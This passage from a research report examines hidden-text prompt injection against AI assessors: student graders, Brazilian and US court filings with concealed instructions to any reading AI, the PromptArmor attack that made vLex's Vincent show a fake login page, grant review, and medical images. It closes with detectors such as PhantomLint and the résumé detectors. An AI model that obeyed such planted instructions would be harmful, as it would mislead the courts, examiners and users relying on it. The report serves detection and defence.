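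The course made manipulation unusually easy. Students could put their work through the grader about 80 times during a two-week assignment and submit whichever result they liked. Chiang and colleagues ran one manipulated submission 20 times and got an average of 3.6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 4.8. Those are the figures one would expect if 36% of the runs gave full marks and the rest gave zero. The chance of getting full marks at least once in five attempts would then be

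$$1 - (1 - 0.36)^5 \approx 0.89$$

A student with only one attempt at using the same text would usually fail. Another manipulated submission got full marks in all 20 runs, and a third consistently got 94 on an assignment marked out of 10.

Some attempts succeeded without fooling the model. The model wrote a long assessment, and separate software searched it for the mark. In one example, the model recognised that the submission deserved no marks but sometimes repeated part of it, and the software took the number in the repeated text as the mark. An operator can fix this fault without changing the model. After seeing the first attempts, the staff rewrote the grader's instructions, but students reported that the grader was still very easy to manipulate.

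The 47% figure can't be used as an estimate for other courses. These students had chosen to study generative AI, could make practice attempts without penalty, and weren't breaking a rule. They also didn't need to hide anything from a human reader, because only the AI grader read their work. Even within the course, 51% of electrical engineering and computer science students tried to manipulate the grader, compared with 27% of liberal arts students. The 47% figure does show that many students will experiment when it is allowed and carries no penalty.

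There appears to be no confirmed public case of a student secretly using hidden text to raise a mark in a course or exam that forbade it. There also appears to be no study of student work like the one by Zhang and colleagues, who searched nearly 200,000 résumés. Without one, nobody knows how common the practice is. Schools are unlikely to discover it by accident, because models that ignore hidden text do not report it.

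Teachers have also used hidden text to catch students who use AI. According to AfroTech, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi hid the word "Madagascar" in an essay question, and 32 of his 35 students failed part of their midterm because they had pasted the question into a chatbot. Such traps test whether students used AI, so they aren't evidence about the risk of students manipulating AI graders.

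### Where language models assign marks

Universities provide the clearest examples of language models that assign marks in practice. Besides the Taiwanese course, *Automated assignment grading with large language models* describes an introductory bioinformatics course that used them to grade written assignments in 2024–25. The models' marks and feedback were comparable to those of human teaching assistants.

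The evidence on national examinations is mostly about plans and trials. Estonia intends to introduce electronic exams at the end of basic school in 2027, and Karjus and colleagues propose that models could help mark them, with a person making the final decision. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and they interpret the Act as ruling out fully automated marking of important exams without meaningful human control. They also mention PTE Academic, an English test with fully automated scoring, but don't say whether it uses a large language model. No national examination body appears to have confirmed publicly that it lets a large language model decide marks on its own.

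For students who write at home, having a chatbot write the essay is also an easier way to get a high mark from an AI grader. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the Estonian upper secondary exam and then mark them, and 19 got full marks. Of 764 essays by real students, one human examiner gave full marks to seven and the other to two, and no essay got full marks from both. The comparison isn't fair, because GPT-4.1 was marking its own work and had the criteria when it wrote, but it suggests that a student who is willing to cheat and can use a chatbot has little need for hidden text. Hidden text would be more useful in a supervised exam where students type their answers without access to AI, which is the situation Milani and colleagues had in mind.

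## Court filings and other legal documents

The evidence on court filings comes from rulings, whereas most of the evidence on hiring and grading comes from experiments. Since May 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States have found hidden text in filings and punished the people who submitted them.

### A labour claim in Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, decided a claim worth R$842,500.87 by a worker who wanted recognition as an employee, severance pay, overtime and a supplement for dangerous work. The petition also contained a one-sentence instruction in white letters on a white background. Any artificial intelligence that read the petition was to contest it superficially and not challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

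The AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces a statement about the case from the regional labour court in Rio Grande do Sul, which developed an AI tool called Galileu. When Galileu processed the petition, it detected the hidden passage, alerted the user and blocked the passage from further processing. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, examined the passage himself before acting. According to Marques's *Prompt injection*, judges and staff in all of Brazil's labour courts use Galileu to help draft rulings, so the court had a system that hidden text might have influenced.

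Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso state bar association, gives a different account of the discovery in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. He says the judge noticed irregularities in the petition and changed the font colour to reveal the sentence. Both accounts could be true if the judge changed the colour after the alert. The court that built Galileu has an obvious interest in crediting it. But a 2026 technical note (*Nota Técnica*) from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, also credits Galileu, based on information from the regional court responsible for Parauapebas.

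The judge treated the hidden sentence as an offence against the dignity of justice, for which the civil procedure code allows a fine of up to 20% of the value of the claim. He set the fine at 10%, about R$84,250 or US$16,000, and made the two lawyers who had filed the petition jointly liable for it. He also reported them to the bar. According to Sagin, the percentage balanced the seriousness of the conduct and the need to deter others against the lack of concrete harm.

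The code normally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge did not apply the exemption because, in his view, a lawyer who sabotages the judicial system is no longer doing the work it protects. He did not blame the worker, who had no part in drafting the petition. He held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any AI followed the instruction.

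Neither the court's statement nor the CNJ's account gives the lawyers' explanation or mentions an appeal.

### Whom the text addressed

The wording of the hidden sentence fits an attack on an AI tool used by the other side's lawyers at least as well as an attack on the court's AI, which is how most accounts present the case. The Portuguese verb in the sentence is *contestar*, and in a Brazilian lawsuit the *contestação* is the defendant's written answer to the claim. Challenging the claimant's documents is also the defendant's job, and a judge drafting a ruling does neither. Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), a Brazilian law firm's newsletter, accordingly describes the sentence as an attempt to make an AI tool prepare "a superficial defence".

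The judge did not decide whether the lawyers were targeting the opposing party's AI or the court's. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* quotes an English translation in which the target is any AI system "used by the opposing party or by the court itself". The injected sentence named no particular tool or user, and the lawyers may have meant it for both. A court's drafting tool that followed it might have overlooked weaknesses in the worker's documents.

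If the defendant's lawyer had asked a chatbot to draft the answer, and the chatbot had left out the best objections, the judge would have received a weak defence with nothing hidden in it. The judge might then have ruled for the worker, even after reading every page with care. Neither a check on the court's own software nor a rule against judges using AI would catch this. Only the lawyer who signed the answer would be in a position to notice, and would have to know which objections were missing.

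None of this happened in Parauapebas, because the defendant never answered the claim. The judge granted part of the claim on that basis, so the hidden sentence did not contribute to the worker's partial win.

### More cases in Brazil

According to Sagin, the state court in Rondônia, Brazil, had published a technical note on hidden commands before the Parauapebas ruling. A note from CIJMG (2026), a centre within the courts of Minas Gerais, treats it as negligence when a lawyer files a brief without checking for precedents invented by a chatbot, but treats hiding commands in a brief as deliberate misconduct and a form of procedural fraud.

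A few days after the ruling, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, announced that it had found such petitions among its own cases. According to the CNJ, the court said it would catalogue the attempts, which could lead to procedural penalties and to administrative and criminal investigations. By November the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to the Veja magazine article *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026).

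Forty filings in one court are strong evidence that the Parauapebas case was not isolated, but the rate depends on how many filings the STJ searched. Forty would be 0.4% of 10,000 filings and 0.004% of a million. The count also excludes any filings the search missed.

The STJ has an AI system that people might have reason to manipulate. Bonin's *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) describes Logos, which the court's judges can use to produce case reports and draft decisions. One of the judges, Luis Felipe Salomão, told Veja that all the systems in daily use have barriers against this kind of fraud.

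Sagin is more sceptical about court systems in general. Based on their public documentation, he thinks most rely on human review, activity logs and staff training, and do not clean the file before the model reads it. He includes his own state's system, LexIA, which also lets the court switch between models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. In the Michigan State grading tests, simple instructions raised marks in 5% of trials with one Claude model and 88% with one Gemini model. Those tests used different versions from LexIA's to mark short answers, so the figures don't transfer to LexIA, but a court could become much easier to manipulate just by switching models.

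Other courts imposed fines over the following months. In June, a judge in Sousa, in the state of Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for hiding commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). In a preliminary ruling, an appeal judge refused the lawyer's urgent request to suspend the decision, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026).

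In Rondônia, the state bar suspended a lawyer while it investigated an alleged prompt injection. Rondônia Dinâmica reports that the bar's president acted on his own initiative because of the publicity and the seriousness of the allegation, before the bar had formally received the court's notice. The bar's council still had to ratify the suspension, and the bar stressed that it was a precaution, not a finding of guilt. A suspension probably harms a lawyer more than the other penalties in these cases, and this one came before any disciplinary hearing.

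The Supreme Federal Court (STF), which decides constitutional questions, found its first case in September. According to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026), the case was detected by a tool that the court's technology staff built to identify malicious interference. Macia (2026) reports in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage. Zanin also referred the matter to the bar and to federal prosecutors. The Parauapebas fine was about 26 times larger, mainly because the judge there tied it to the value of the claim.

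This lawyer admitted hiding the text, took personal responsibility and said that his client, a civil servant who had lost her post, knew nothing about it. He wrote that he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had never examined his argument.

Unlike the sentence in Parauapebas, the hidden text in this case is mostly data injection. Macia found two identical passages under a heading that introduced them as strong arguments for granting the appeal. They set out the lawyer's case in more than 400 words and suggested the result he wanted. A model that ignored every command could still include those arguments in its summary of the appeal. The other side could not see the arguments, so it had no chance to answer them.

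Within a week, Moraes fined a second lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands in a petition. Pontes (2026) reports in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* that this lawyer was defending someone accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on Brazil's government buildings.

It is unclear how common the practice is. IAB's *Indicacao no 61 2026 Inteligencia Artificial no Poder Judiciario* (2026), a document from the Brazilian bar institute, refers to a growing number of incidents. In June, a BBC News Brasil report on cases in three states, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026), quoted a description of them as only the tip of the iceberg. That may be right, but courts began looking much harder after Parauapebas, and more searching finds more cases even if lawyers' behaviour stays the same. Searching may also explain why so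 many of the known cases are Brazilian, since some of Brazil's courts now run software that looks for hidden text. Brazil's courts also use a great deal of AI, which gives lawyers a reason to try to manipulate it.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In the American case, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, had sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, a request to win because the other side had failed to do something the rules required. The motion contained tiny white text telling any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with it, but the court did not use AI to review filings.

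Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text when he noticed unusual white space in filings he was reading on paper. White letters don't show on a printed page, but they still take up room. The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott's next filings contained more hidden messages, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon clip.

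Elliott told 404 Media, for its article *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, that he had been auditing the court. He argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI would react to it and so reveal that the court was using one. In fact, a person found the text while reading a printout. An AI could also have reacted without Elliott knowing, because he would not have seen its summary of his motion and could not have told from a decision in his favour whether AI had helped to produce it. Nor did an audit require the hidden text to ask for agreement. The same objection applies to the authors who described their hidden requests for praise as traps for lazy peer reviewers.

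On 6 August, Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott has to bring paper copies to the court in person, but the lawsuit continues. The lawyers Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

Spader had no American precedent to follow, so he relied on the good-faith certification that accompanies every filing in Connecticut and on the court's inherent powers. He mentioned Parauapebas only as an illustration. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private message from one side to the judge that the other side cannot answer. Like the judge in Parauapebas, he did not need proof that the text had any effect, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Lee and Wood, 2026, *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*).

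Spader also wrote that the instruction was aimed at "whatever tool any reader might use", which would include any tool the opposing lawyer used. Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI in June 2026, but it requires people to verify what their own AI tools produce. The rule was written to address invented citations, which anyone can look up, and it doesn't cover tampering with what someone else's tool will read.

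404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT denied the motion. When the reporters then asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it.

This single test supports very little. The reporters don't describe running a copy of the motion without the hidden text, so the test can't show whether the text affected the answer. ChatGPT's account of its own reasoning is also weak evidence, because it mentioned the injection only when asked and may not have detected it before then. The reply does suggest that the file-reading software passed the hidden text to the model, even though Elliott failed to persuade ChatGPT on that occasion.

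### Contracts, disclosure and research tools

Lawyers use AI on many documents that never reach a judge, and the other side often supplies these documents. The clearest published test of such a tool was on Vincent, the AI assistant in the legal research platform vLex. Lee and Wood report that more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments use vLex.

In December 2025, the security firm PromptArmor put hidden text in a document and asked Vincent, vLex's AI assistant, to extract the document's quotations. Vincent's answer included the hidden material, and a fake vLex login page appeared over the chat window. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it.

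The demonstration proves that hidden text in a document could control what a commercial legal product showed its user. No comparable demonstration appears to exist for a named hiring product. But PromptArmor was looking for ways to steal passwords and data. As Lee and Wood describe the test, it did not examine how often the attack would succeed, or whether hidden text could make Vincent misstate the law or summarise a case unfairly.

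Lee and Wood conclude that the attempts on courts were far less dangerous than the attack on Vincent. They rank the incidents by whether anything inspects the document before the model reads it and by what the tool can do with the model's output. This is a sensible way to rank security risks. It is less useful for judging unfairness to the other party, because a tool that only writes summaries cannot harm a computer but could still cause someone to lose a case.

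The published warnings about contracts and disclosure are mostly hypothetical. Spader told lawyers to be careful when giving their own AI tools material from the other side, such as document productions, witness statements and expert reports. Bush and Gray extend the warning to contract review and point out that a manipulated summary may look accurate. These are reasonable inferences from how language models work, but neither the judge nor the two lawyers tested a tool.

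Results from other settings give some idea of what a test might find. In the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, attacks succeeded much more often when models compared summaries than when they compared answers in logic or mathematics. Much legal work is closer to comparing summaries, because questions such as whether an indemnity clause is unusually harsh have no single right answer that software could use to check the model.

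Testing a contract tool would need a different measure from the ones for résumés and essays, because the tool usually lists problems instead of giving a score. An auditor could take contracts with known harmful clauses and count how many the tool reports, first in clean copies and then in copies with injected text. Clean reruns matter here too, because the count can vary without any injection. Suppose the contracts contain 50 harmful clauses, and the tool reports 45 of them on the first run, 43 on a clean rerun and 30 with injected text. The injection then accounts for about 13 of the 20 missed clauses, since the tool missed seven on the clean rerun. The auditor would also need to check which clauses the tool stopped reporting, because omitting one penalty clause can matter more than omitting a dozen formalities.

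Disclosure, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side hands over relevant documents, has more in common with hiring. A firm that receives 100,000 documents may use AI to decide which ones a lawyer reads. If the tool marks a document as irrelevant, nobody may ever look at it, as with a candidate whom the ICO's example tool rated red. This gives the sender a reason to manipulate the tool, but doing so is risky. Adding text to an old email alters evidence, which is more serious than hiding a sentence in one's own brief, and the original may survive on someone else's computer.

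Patents are unusual because the rules favour machine-readable files. Since January 2024, anyone applying for an ordinary US patent has had to supply the main text as a DOCX file or pay a surcharge, currently $430 for a large company. Examiners have used an AI similarity search since 2022 to look for earlier inventions. Bush and Gray warn that hidden instructions to an examiner's tools could make a patent unenforceable.

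The similarity search only compares the content of documents, so hidden instructions are probably not the main concern. Hidden technical content could matter more if it changed which earlier patents the search returned. Bush and Gray also point out that competitors can submit earlier publications to an applicant's file, so a company that wants a rival's patent to be narrow has a motive and a way to put a document in front of the examiner. Bush and Gray cite no case in which anyone has tried this.

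### Has hidden text changed a ruling?

The court cases show that people hide text in filings to influence AI, including in real disputes over large sums. No published case appears to show that the text changed a ruling. In Connecticut, there was no AI to influence; in Parauapebas, Galileu blocked the text; and in the first STF case, Zanin said he does not use AI in his analysis.

These cases are weak evidence of how often hidden text works, because a judge can punish only the attempts that somebody finds. If the text is found before the decision, the judge can disregard it. If an attempt succeeded, the ruling would look ordinary and no one would have a reason to check the file again. The judges in Parauapebas and Connecticut also treated the attempt itself as the offence, so neither needed to find out what the text would have done to a model.

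Researchers could look for undetected cases in Codex, a national database that, according to Sagin, held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text by 2023. A search for sentences that address an AI would find many hidden instructions, but researchers would have to check the original files to confirm that the text was invisible. Hidden arguments like those in the STF case would be much harder to find, because in plain text they read like any other part of an appeal.

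The STJ could measure the effect on its own system without a search of that size. It already has at least 40 filings with hidden commands, and its Logos tool writes case reports and draft decisions. Staff could run each filing through a test copy of Logos, first as submitted and then with the hidden text removed, and repeat both runs to allow for random variation. They would have to switch off the barriers for some runs to learn whether the model itself resists the commands or the barriers stop them. If none of the 40 drafts changed, the commands' true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. If several changed, the court would know which past cases to reopen first.

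## Grant review and other settings with little evidence

Funders usually send each grant proposal to several outside experts, and a panel then uses their reviews to rank the proposals. As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a hidden instruction in a grant proposal, and no published experiment that added one and measured the effect. But language models do assess some proposals, sometimes with the funder's approval and sometimes against its rules.

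### Reviewers who use AI against the rules

Many large public funders forbid their reviewers to assess proposals with chatbots. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a ban in 2023, followed the same year by the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to *Playing it Smart with AI in Proposal Writing and Review* (Markin, 2025). Both agencies worried mainly about confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes a proposal into a chatbot gives someone's unpublished idea to an outside company. The NIH repeated its ban in May (NIH, 2026). The NSF's notice concerns tools outside its own firewall, so the agency could still approve others.

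The European Research Council (ERC) also objects to reviewers delegating their work. In *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the ERC bars reviewers from asking a model for a summary, an assessment or a first draft of a review, even if the model runs on their own computer. The ban on summaries matters because hidden text in a proposal could distort a summary and so influence even a reviewer who writes the whole review personally. The ERC does let reviewers polish their language with AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, forbids even that, according to *Funding Agency AI Policies*, a comparison of funders' rules by the software company thesify.

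Some reviewers seem to ignore such rules. Markin mentions that the Australian Research Council introduced its ban after finding reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written.

The Dutch funder NWO has also banned hidden prompts. Erasmus Magazine's *NWO bans secret AI prompts in grant applications* points out that this seems unnecessary, since NWO's reviewers must now formally confirm that they haven't used AI. A spokesperson replied that NWO can't rule out that an outside reviewer will use it anyway, and that NWO may itself explore using AI in reviews. The article's examples of hidden prompts come from the research papers exposed in 2025, not from grant proposals.

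If only one reviewer breaks the rules by using a chatbot, hidden text can affect only that reviewer's score. Three or four experts normally score each UKRI proposal from 1 to 6, according to *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026). If hidden text raises one of four scores by two points, the proposal's average rises by half a point. That could decide a close case, because UKRI funds only about 19% of competitive applications. But the applicant can't know whether any reviewer will use a chatbot, and the panel may wonder why one score is so much higher than the other three.

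### Funders that use AI themselves

If the funder uses AI to sort proposals, every proposal goes through the same system, and hidden text can work without any reviewer breaking a rule. Rising application numbers give funders a strong reason to consider using AI this way. The number of competitive applications that UKRI assesses has nearly doubled since 2017, according to Thorne and colleagues. Grove, in *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, reports a prediction that newer AI systems will push numbers even higher in 2026. Research organisations are exploring AI-assisted screening as one response, according to Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI*, a report on a September 2026 workshop that more than 40 of them attended.

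The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona screens biomedical proposals with three algorithms trained on successful past applications. According to *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, the software suggests removing immature proposals before peer review, and a human overseer decides. Briefly's news digest *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 proposals in one round. People reinstated 46 of these and rejected the other 76. Experts then reviewed the remaining 638 proposals, and the foundation funded 34.

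People overruled the software in 38% of the flagged cases, so they were doing more than approving its suggestions. But they checked only flagged proposals, so a weak proposal that got past the algorithms with hidden text would go straight to peer review. The applicant would gain little, because only about 5% of the reviewed proposals won funding, and a weak one would have a lower chance. Hidden instructions may not work on this system, because software trained to recognise weak proposals doesn't necessarily follow them, although hidden content could still affect its classification.

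People had a much smaller role in a British case. In June 2026, CRANE (2026), a cybersecurity research network supported by UKRI, invited proposals for a total of about £580,000 in funding. The call document said that CRANE might use AI tools in the initial assessment, but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and a panel would make the final ranking decisions. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them. After a backlash from academics, CRANE promised to redo the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

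CRANE's assurance about the panel could still have been literally true, since a panel can make the final ranking of the proposals that remain. The rejected applicants were worse off than the job candidates rated red in the ICO's example, whose applications a manager at least glanced at. If the software always rejects the bottom half, hidden text that gets one proposal through also causes another to be rejected unread.

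The call document refers only to "AI tools", so it doesn't show whether CRANE used a language model that could follow a hidden instruction. The applicants would have known about this weakness, since they were cybersecurity researchers and the call invited projects on protecting AI decision-support systems from manipulation. There is no published evidence that any of them tried to exploit it.

Other funders are moving more slowly or have disclosed less. *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, reports that the American health research agency ARPA-H intends to use secure language models to help with the initial review for one programme. In September 2026, UKRI announced that it would start with a retrospective trial comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI has also funded a project, described in the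 Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, to test AI in four roles, including screening out weak proposals and acting as a third reviewer.

Published evidence on accuracy doesn't support letting AI reject proposals on its own. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) compared models' scores with experts' scores for Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The best model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between two reviewers' scores.

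To see what 0.33 would mean for a filter, suppose that both sets of scores follow a bell curve and that the AI rejects the half it scores lowest. The share of the experts' top half that it would reject is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin(0.33)}{\pi} \approx 0.39$$

Even if no one manipulated the filter, it would reject nearly four in ten of the better proposals. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse. But a filter that makes so many mistakes gives even applicants with good proposals a motive to influence it.

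### What tests on papers suggest

Tests on research papers and student essays are the best available guide to how hidden text would affect a proposal's score. The tasks are very similar, since in each a model judges a document against partly subjective criteria and the author has a stake in the result. In the Wharton tests on long papers, the effect of a simple instruction depended heavily on the model, and the same is probably true for proposals.

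A test on papers also suggests that a panel might not notice a manipulated review, because the comments would look ordinary and the score only slightly generous. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), hidden instructions modestly raised the scores in AI reviews but barely changed the topics the reviews covered. On a measure of difference where 0 means identical, reviews of papers with and without the instructions differed by 0.0003 in the strengths they discussed and 0.0010 in the weaknesses.

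Thorne and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment. They planted 42 kinds of fault, such as an inflated budget or an unrealistic timetable, in six real proposals submitted to EPSRC, UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council. They then checked whether a language model's review criticised each fault. Of the three methods they tried, reviewing the proposal section by section worked best, but all three missed most of the faults in clarity.

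None of the planted changes was a hidden instruction, but a funder could use the same method to test the effect of one by replacing the planted fault with injected text. It would then compare the scores with those for the unaltered proposal, which it would score more than once to measure random variation. Thorne and colleagues ran their models on isolated computers, so this test needn't expose anyone's proposal. A test with only six proposals could show that a weakness exists, but not how often it would change a result.

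A proposal with a higher AI score would also have to pass the rest of the review. A panel discusses proposals individually and may know the applicants' earlier work. UKRI plans to add in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. These steps offer no protection when AI rejects proposals before the panel meets, because hidden text then only has to get the proposal to the next stage.

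Grant applicants get far fewer attempts than job applicants. CRANE let each member lead only one proposal, and the NIH accepts at most six applications a year from one researcher, with some exceptions, according to thesify. The graduate in the New York Times story sent about 30 job applications with hidden prompts. A job applicant who gets caught can also try another employer, but a researcher may depend on the same few funders throughout their career. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows misconduct involving generative AI to be punished with a ban on further applications for any period, including indefinitely.

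The risk of a ban probably deters many researchers. But a grant can pay for years of work, and most proposals fail, so the temptation to manipulate the review is greater than with a single job application. Nobody has published data on which effect is stronger.

### Why attempts could stay secret

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because outsiders can't read the proposals. Funders keep them confidential because they contain unpublished ideas. CRANE, for example, promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers. By contrast, journalists found the 2025 preprints by searching a public archive, and judges' rulings described hidden text.

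A funder that found hidden text could reject the proposal and tell only the applicant. But funders sometimes disclose misconduct in general terms. The Austrian funder FWF, for example, has announced that it received "a few applications" with invented or inaccurate material from AI tools, and that it can respond with an application ban. The first case of hidden text in a proposal may become public through a similar notice.

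Reviewers have their own reason not to report hidden text. A reviewer who discovered it because a chatbot gave a strange answer would have to admit to uploading a confidential proposal.

Even a funder that searched for hidden instructions might find none, because each round contains relatively few proposals. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés, a round of 714 proposals would contain about seven with hidden text of any kind, and the chance that at least one would contain a hidden instruction is only about 40%. Several funders would have to search their files and combine the counts to get a useful estimate. They could do this without showing the proposals to outsiders, and UKRI could include such a search in its retrospective trial.

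Funders may also keep their scoring methods secret. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) argues that applicants who knew the details could write for the model instead of improving their research. But secrecy also stops independent researchers from testing the system. Bicakci proposes a signed record that lets an auditor verify which model, criteria and version of the proposal the funder used. He treats hidden instructions in proposals as a threat but doesn't measure how well an attack would work.

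### Consultations, medical images and theses

Some digital democracy projects use language models to turn many people's opinions into one statement of common ground. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero et al., 2025) tested whether injected text could change such statements. In tests on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, the attacks tilted statements more effectively when the consensus was ambiguous. This is troubling for public consultation, because officials most need an accurate summary when opinion is unclear. Readers of the finished statement would also find it hard to tell that one contribution had counted for too much.

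Models that interpret medical images are vulnerable too. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology* (2025), Clusmann and colleagues tried 594 attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found all four susceptible. Some of the instructions were inside the image, where a person would be unlikely to notice them. These images have no text layer, so comparing extracted text with the visible page wouldn't reveal the instructions. The result also shows that reading pages as images doesn't by itself make an AI assessor safe. It is weaker evidence about cheating by the person being assessed, since patients normally want doctors to find a tumour, and an attacker would need a way to alter the image.

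*PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool for finding hidden prompts and reports that they have also appeared in real doctoral and coursework theses and in a book chapter. One thesis contained an instruction that seemed designed to ruin any AI summary of it. An examiner who relied on a chatbot would have received nonsense, which might have revealed the examiner's use of AI but would probably not have earned the student a better mark.

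## Detecting hidden text

Software can find hidden text by comparing the text it extracts from a file with what a person would see on the page. Words that appear only in the extracted text are hidden, whatever they say and however the applicant concealed them, so this method can reveal a list of skills as well as a command. It can't show why the words are there, and many files contain harmless hidden text, so a detector also has to distinguish that text from attempts to influence the assessor.

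### Comparing the file with the page

*PhantomLint* first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known injections. For each one, it finds the smallest area of the page that should contain the passage, makes an image of that area and runs character recognition on it. If the recognised text lacks some of the extracted words, those words are probably hidden. The area has to be small because the same words may appear visibly elsewhere on the page.

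A detector that reads only the extracted text can't distinguish hidden text from visible text. The *PhantomLint* paper prints several injections in visible text as examples, so such a detector would probably flag the paper.

The tool found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, including 65 CVs, and didn't flag six documents with visible prompts. But its developer collected the documents by searching the web for familiar phrases, and the tool looks for similar phrases, so this result doesn't show how well it handles unfamiliar wording. Its standard phrase list contains only commands and praise, so a hidden list of programming languages would probably never reach the image comparison.

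The detector also has to examine the same text as the assessor. In tests for *PhantomLint*, ChatGPT could read some hidden text that a common extraction program skipped. A detector built on that program would have missed that text.

Hidden text is easier to detect in the original file than in extracted text. Many systems convert a PDF to plain text before checking it, which discards the size, colour and position of the words. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) measured how this loss affects detection, using 29,322 synthetic PDFs, about a third of which contained hidden commands. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for detecting prompt injection, found only 25% of the injected files in the test set when given only the extracted text. A detector that also used the PDF's structure found 971 of 973.

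That detector did worse on some kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training. One kind spelled out its message as an acrostic, and the detector rated the injected file riskier than a harmless copy in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Another model, which used only word frequencies, got a perfect score on the main test, but it had relied partly on markers and stock phrases that the researchers' software had added to the injected files. A vendor's perfect score could have a similar cause.

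### Two detectors built for résumés

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for their study of hireEZ's résumés, and the company now uses both. The Hybrid Cascade Detector, which produced the study's estimate that about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, works in two steps:

1. Four rules examine each piece of text in the PDF. They look for tiny type, for text that nearly matches its background, and for places where an image of the page is almost uniform or has almost no ink although the file contains text there.
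2. A language model reads only the passages that broke a rule and decides whether each is a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident. The detector flags the résumé if the model considers any passage deliberate.

Only about 2% of résumés reach the second step.

The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer has no such rules. It turns every page into an image and gives the images and the extracted text to a vision model (a language model that can also interpret images). The model lists any extracted text that isn't visible in the images and judges whether someone hid it deliberately. The analyzer may therefore catch a new way of hiding text that the rules don't cover.

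Both detectors return the suspicious passage, so a reviewer can check one excerpt instead of the whole résumé.

The researchers ran the detectors on the 83,277 résumés in the Applicant Match dataset, and both returned valid results for 62,029. The validation therefore excludes about a quarter of the dataset. The researchers attribute most of the failures to the visual detector timing out, mainly on unusually long résumés. Operators of such a detector should record any file it couldn't finish as unchecked, not clean.

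The researchers then reviewed samples by hand. They counted a detection as correct only if the passage was in the file, a person could not easily see it, and its content looked like an attempt to manipulate screening.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |

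These samples give the precision of each detector, which is the share of flagged résumés that are truly manipulated:

$$\text{cascade} = \frac{517 + 0.60 \times 276}{793} \approx 86.1\%$$

$$\text{visual} = \frac{517 + 41}{602} \approx 92.7\%$$

Together, the cascade and visual detectors found about 724 real cases of manipulation, of which the cascade detector caught 94% and the visual detector 77%. Their true recall (the share of all manipulated résumés that each detector flags) may be lower, because both may have missed the same files. The manual check of 100 résumés that neither had flagged was too small to rule out many such misses. The cascade detector's true recall could therefore be as low as about 27%, though nothing in the study suggests that it is.

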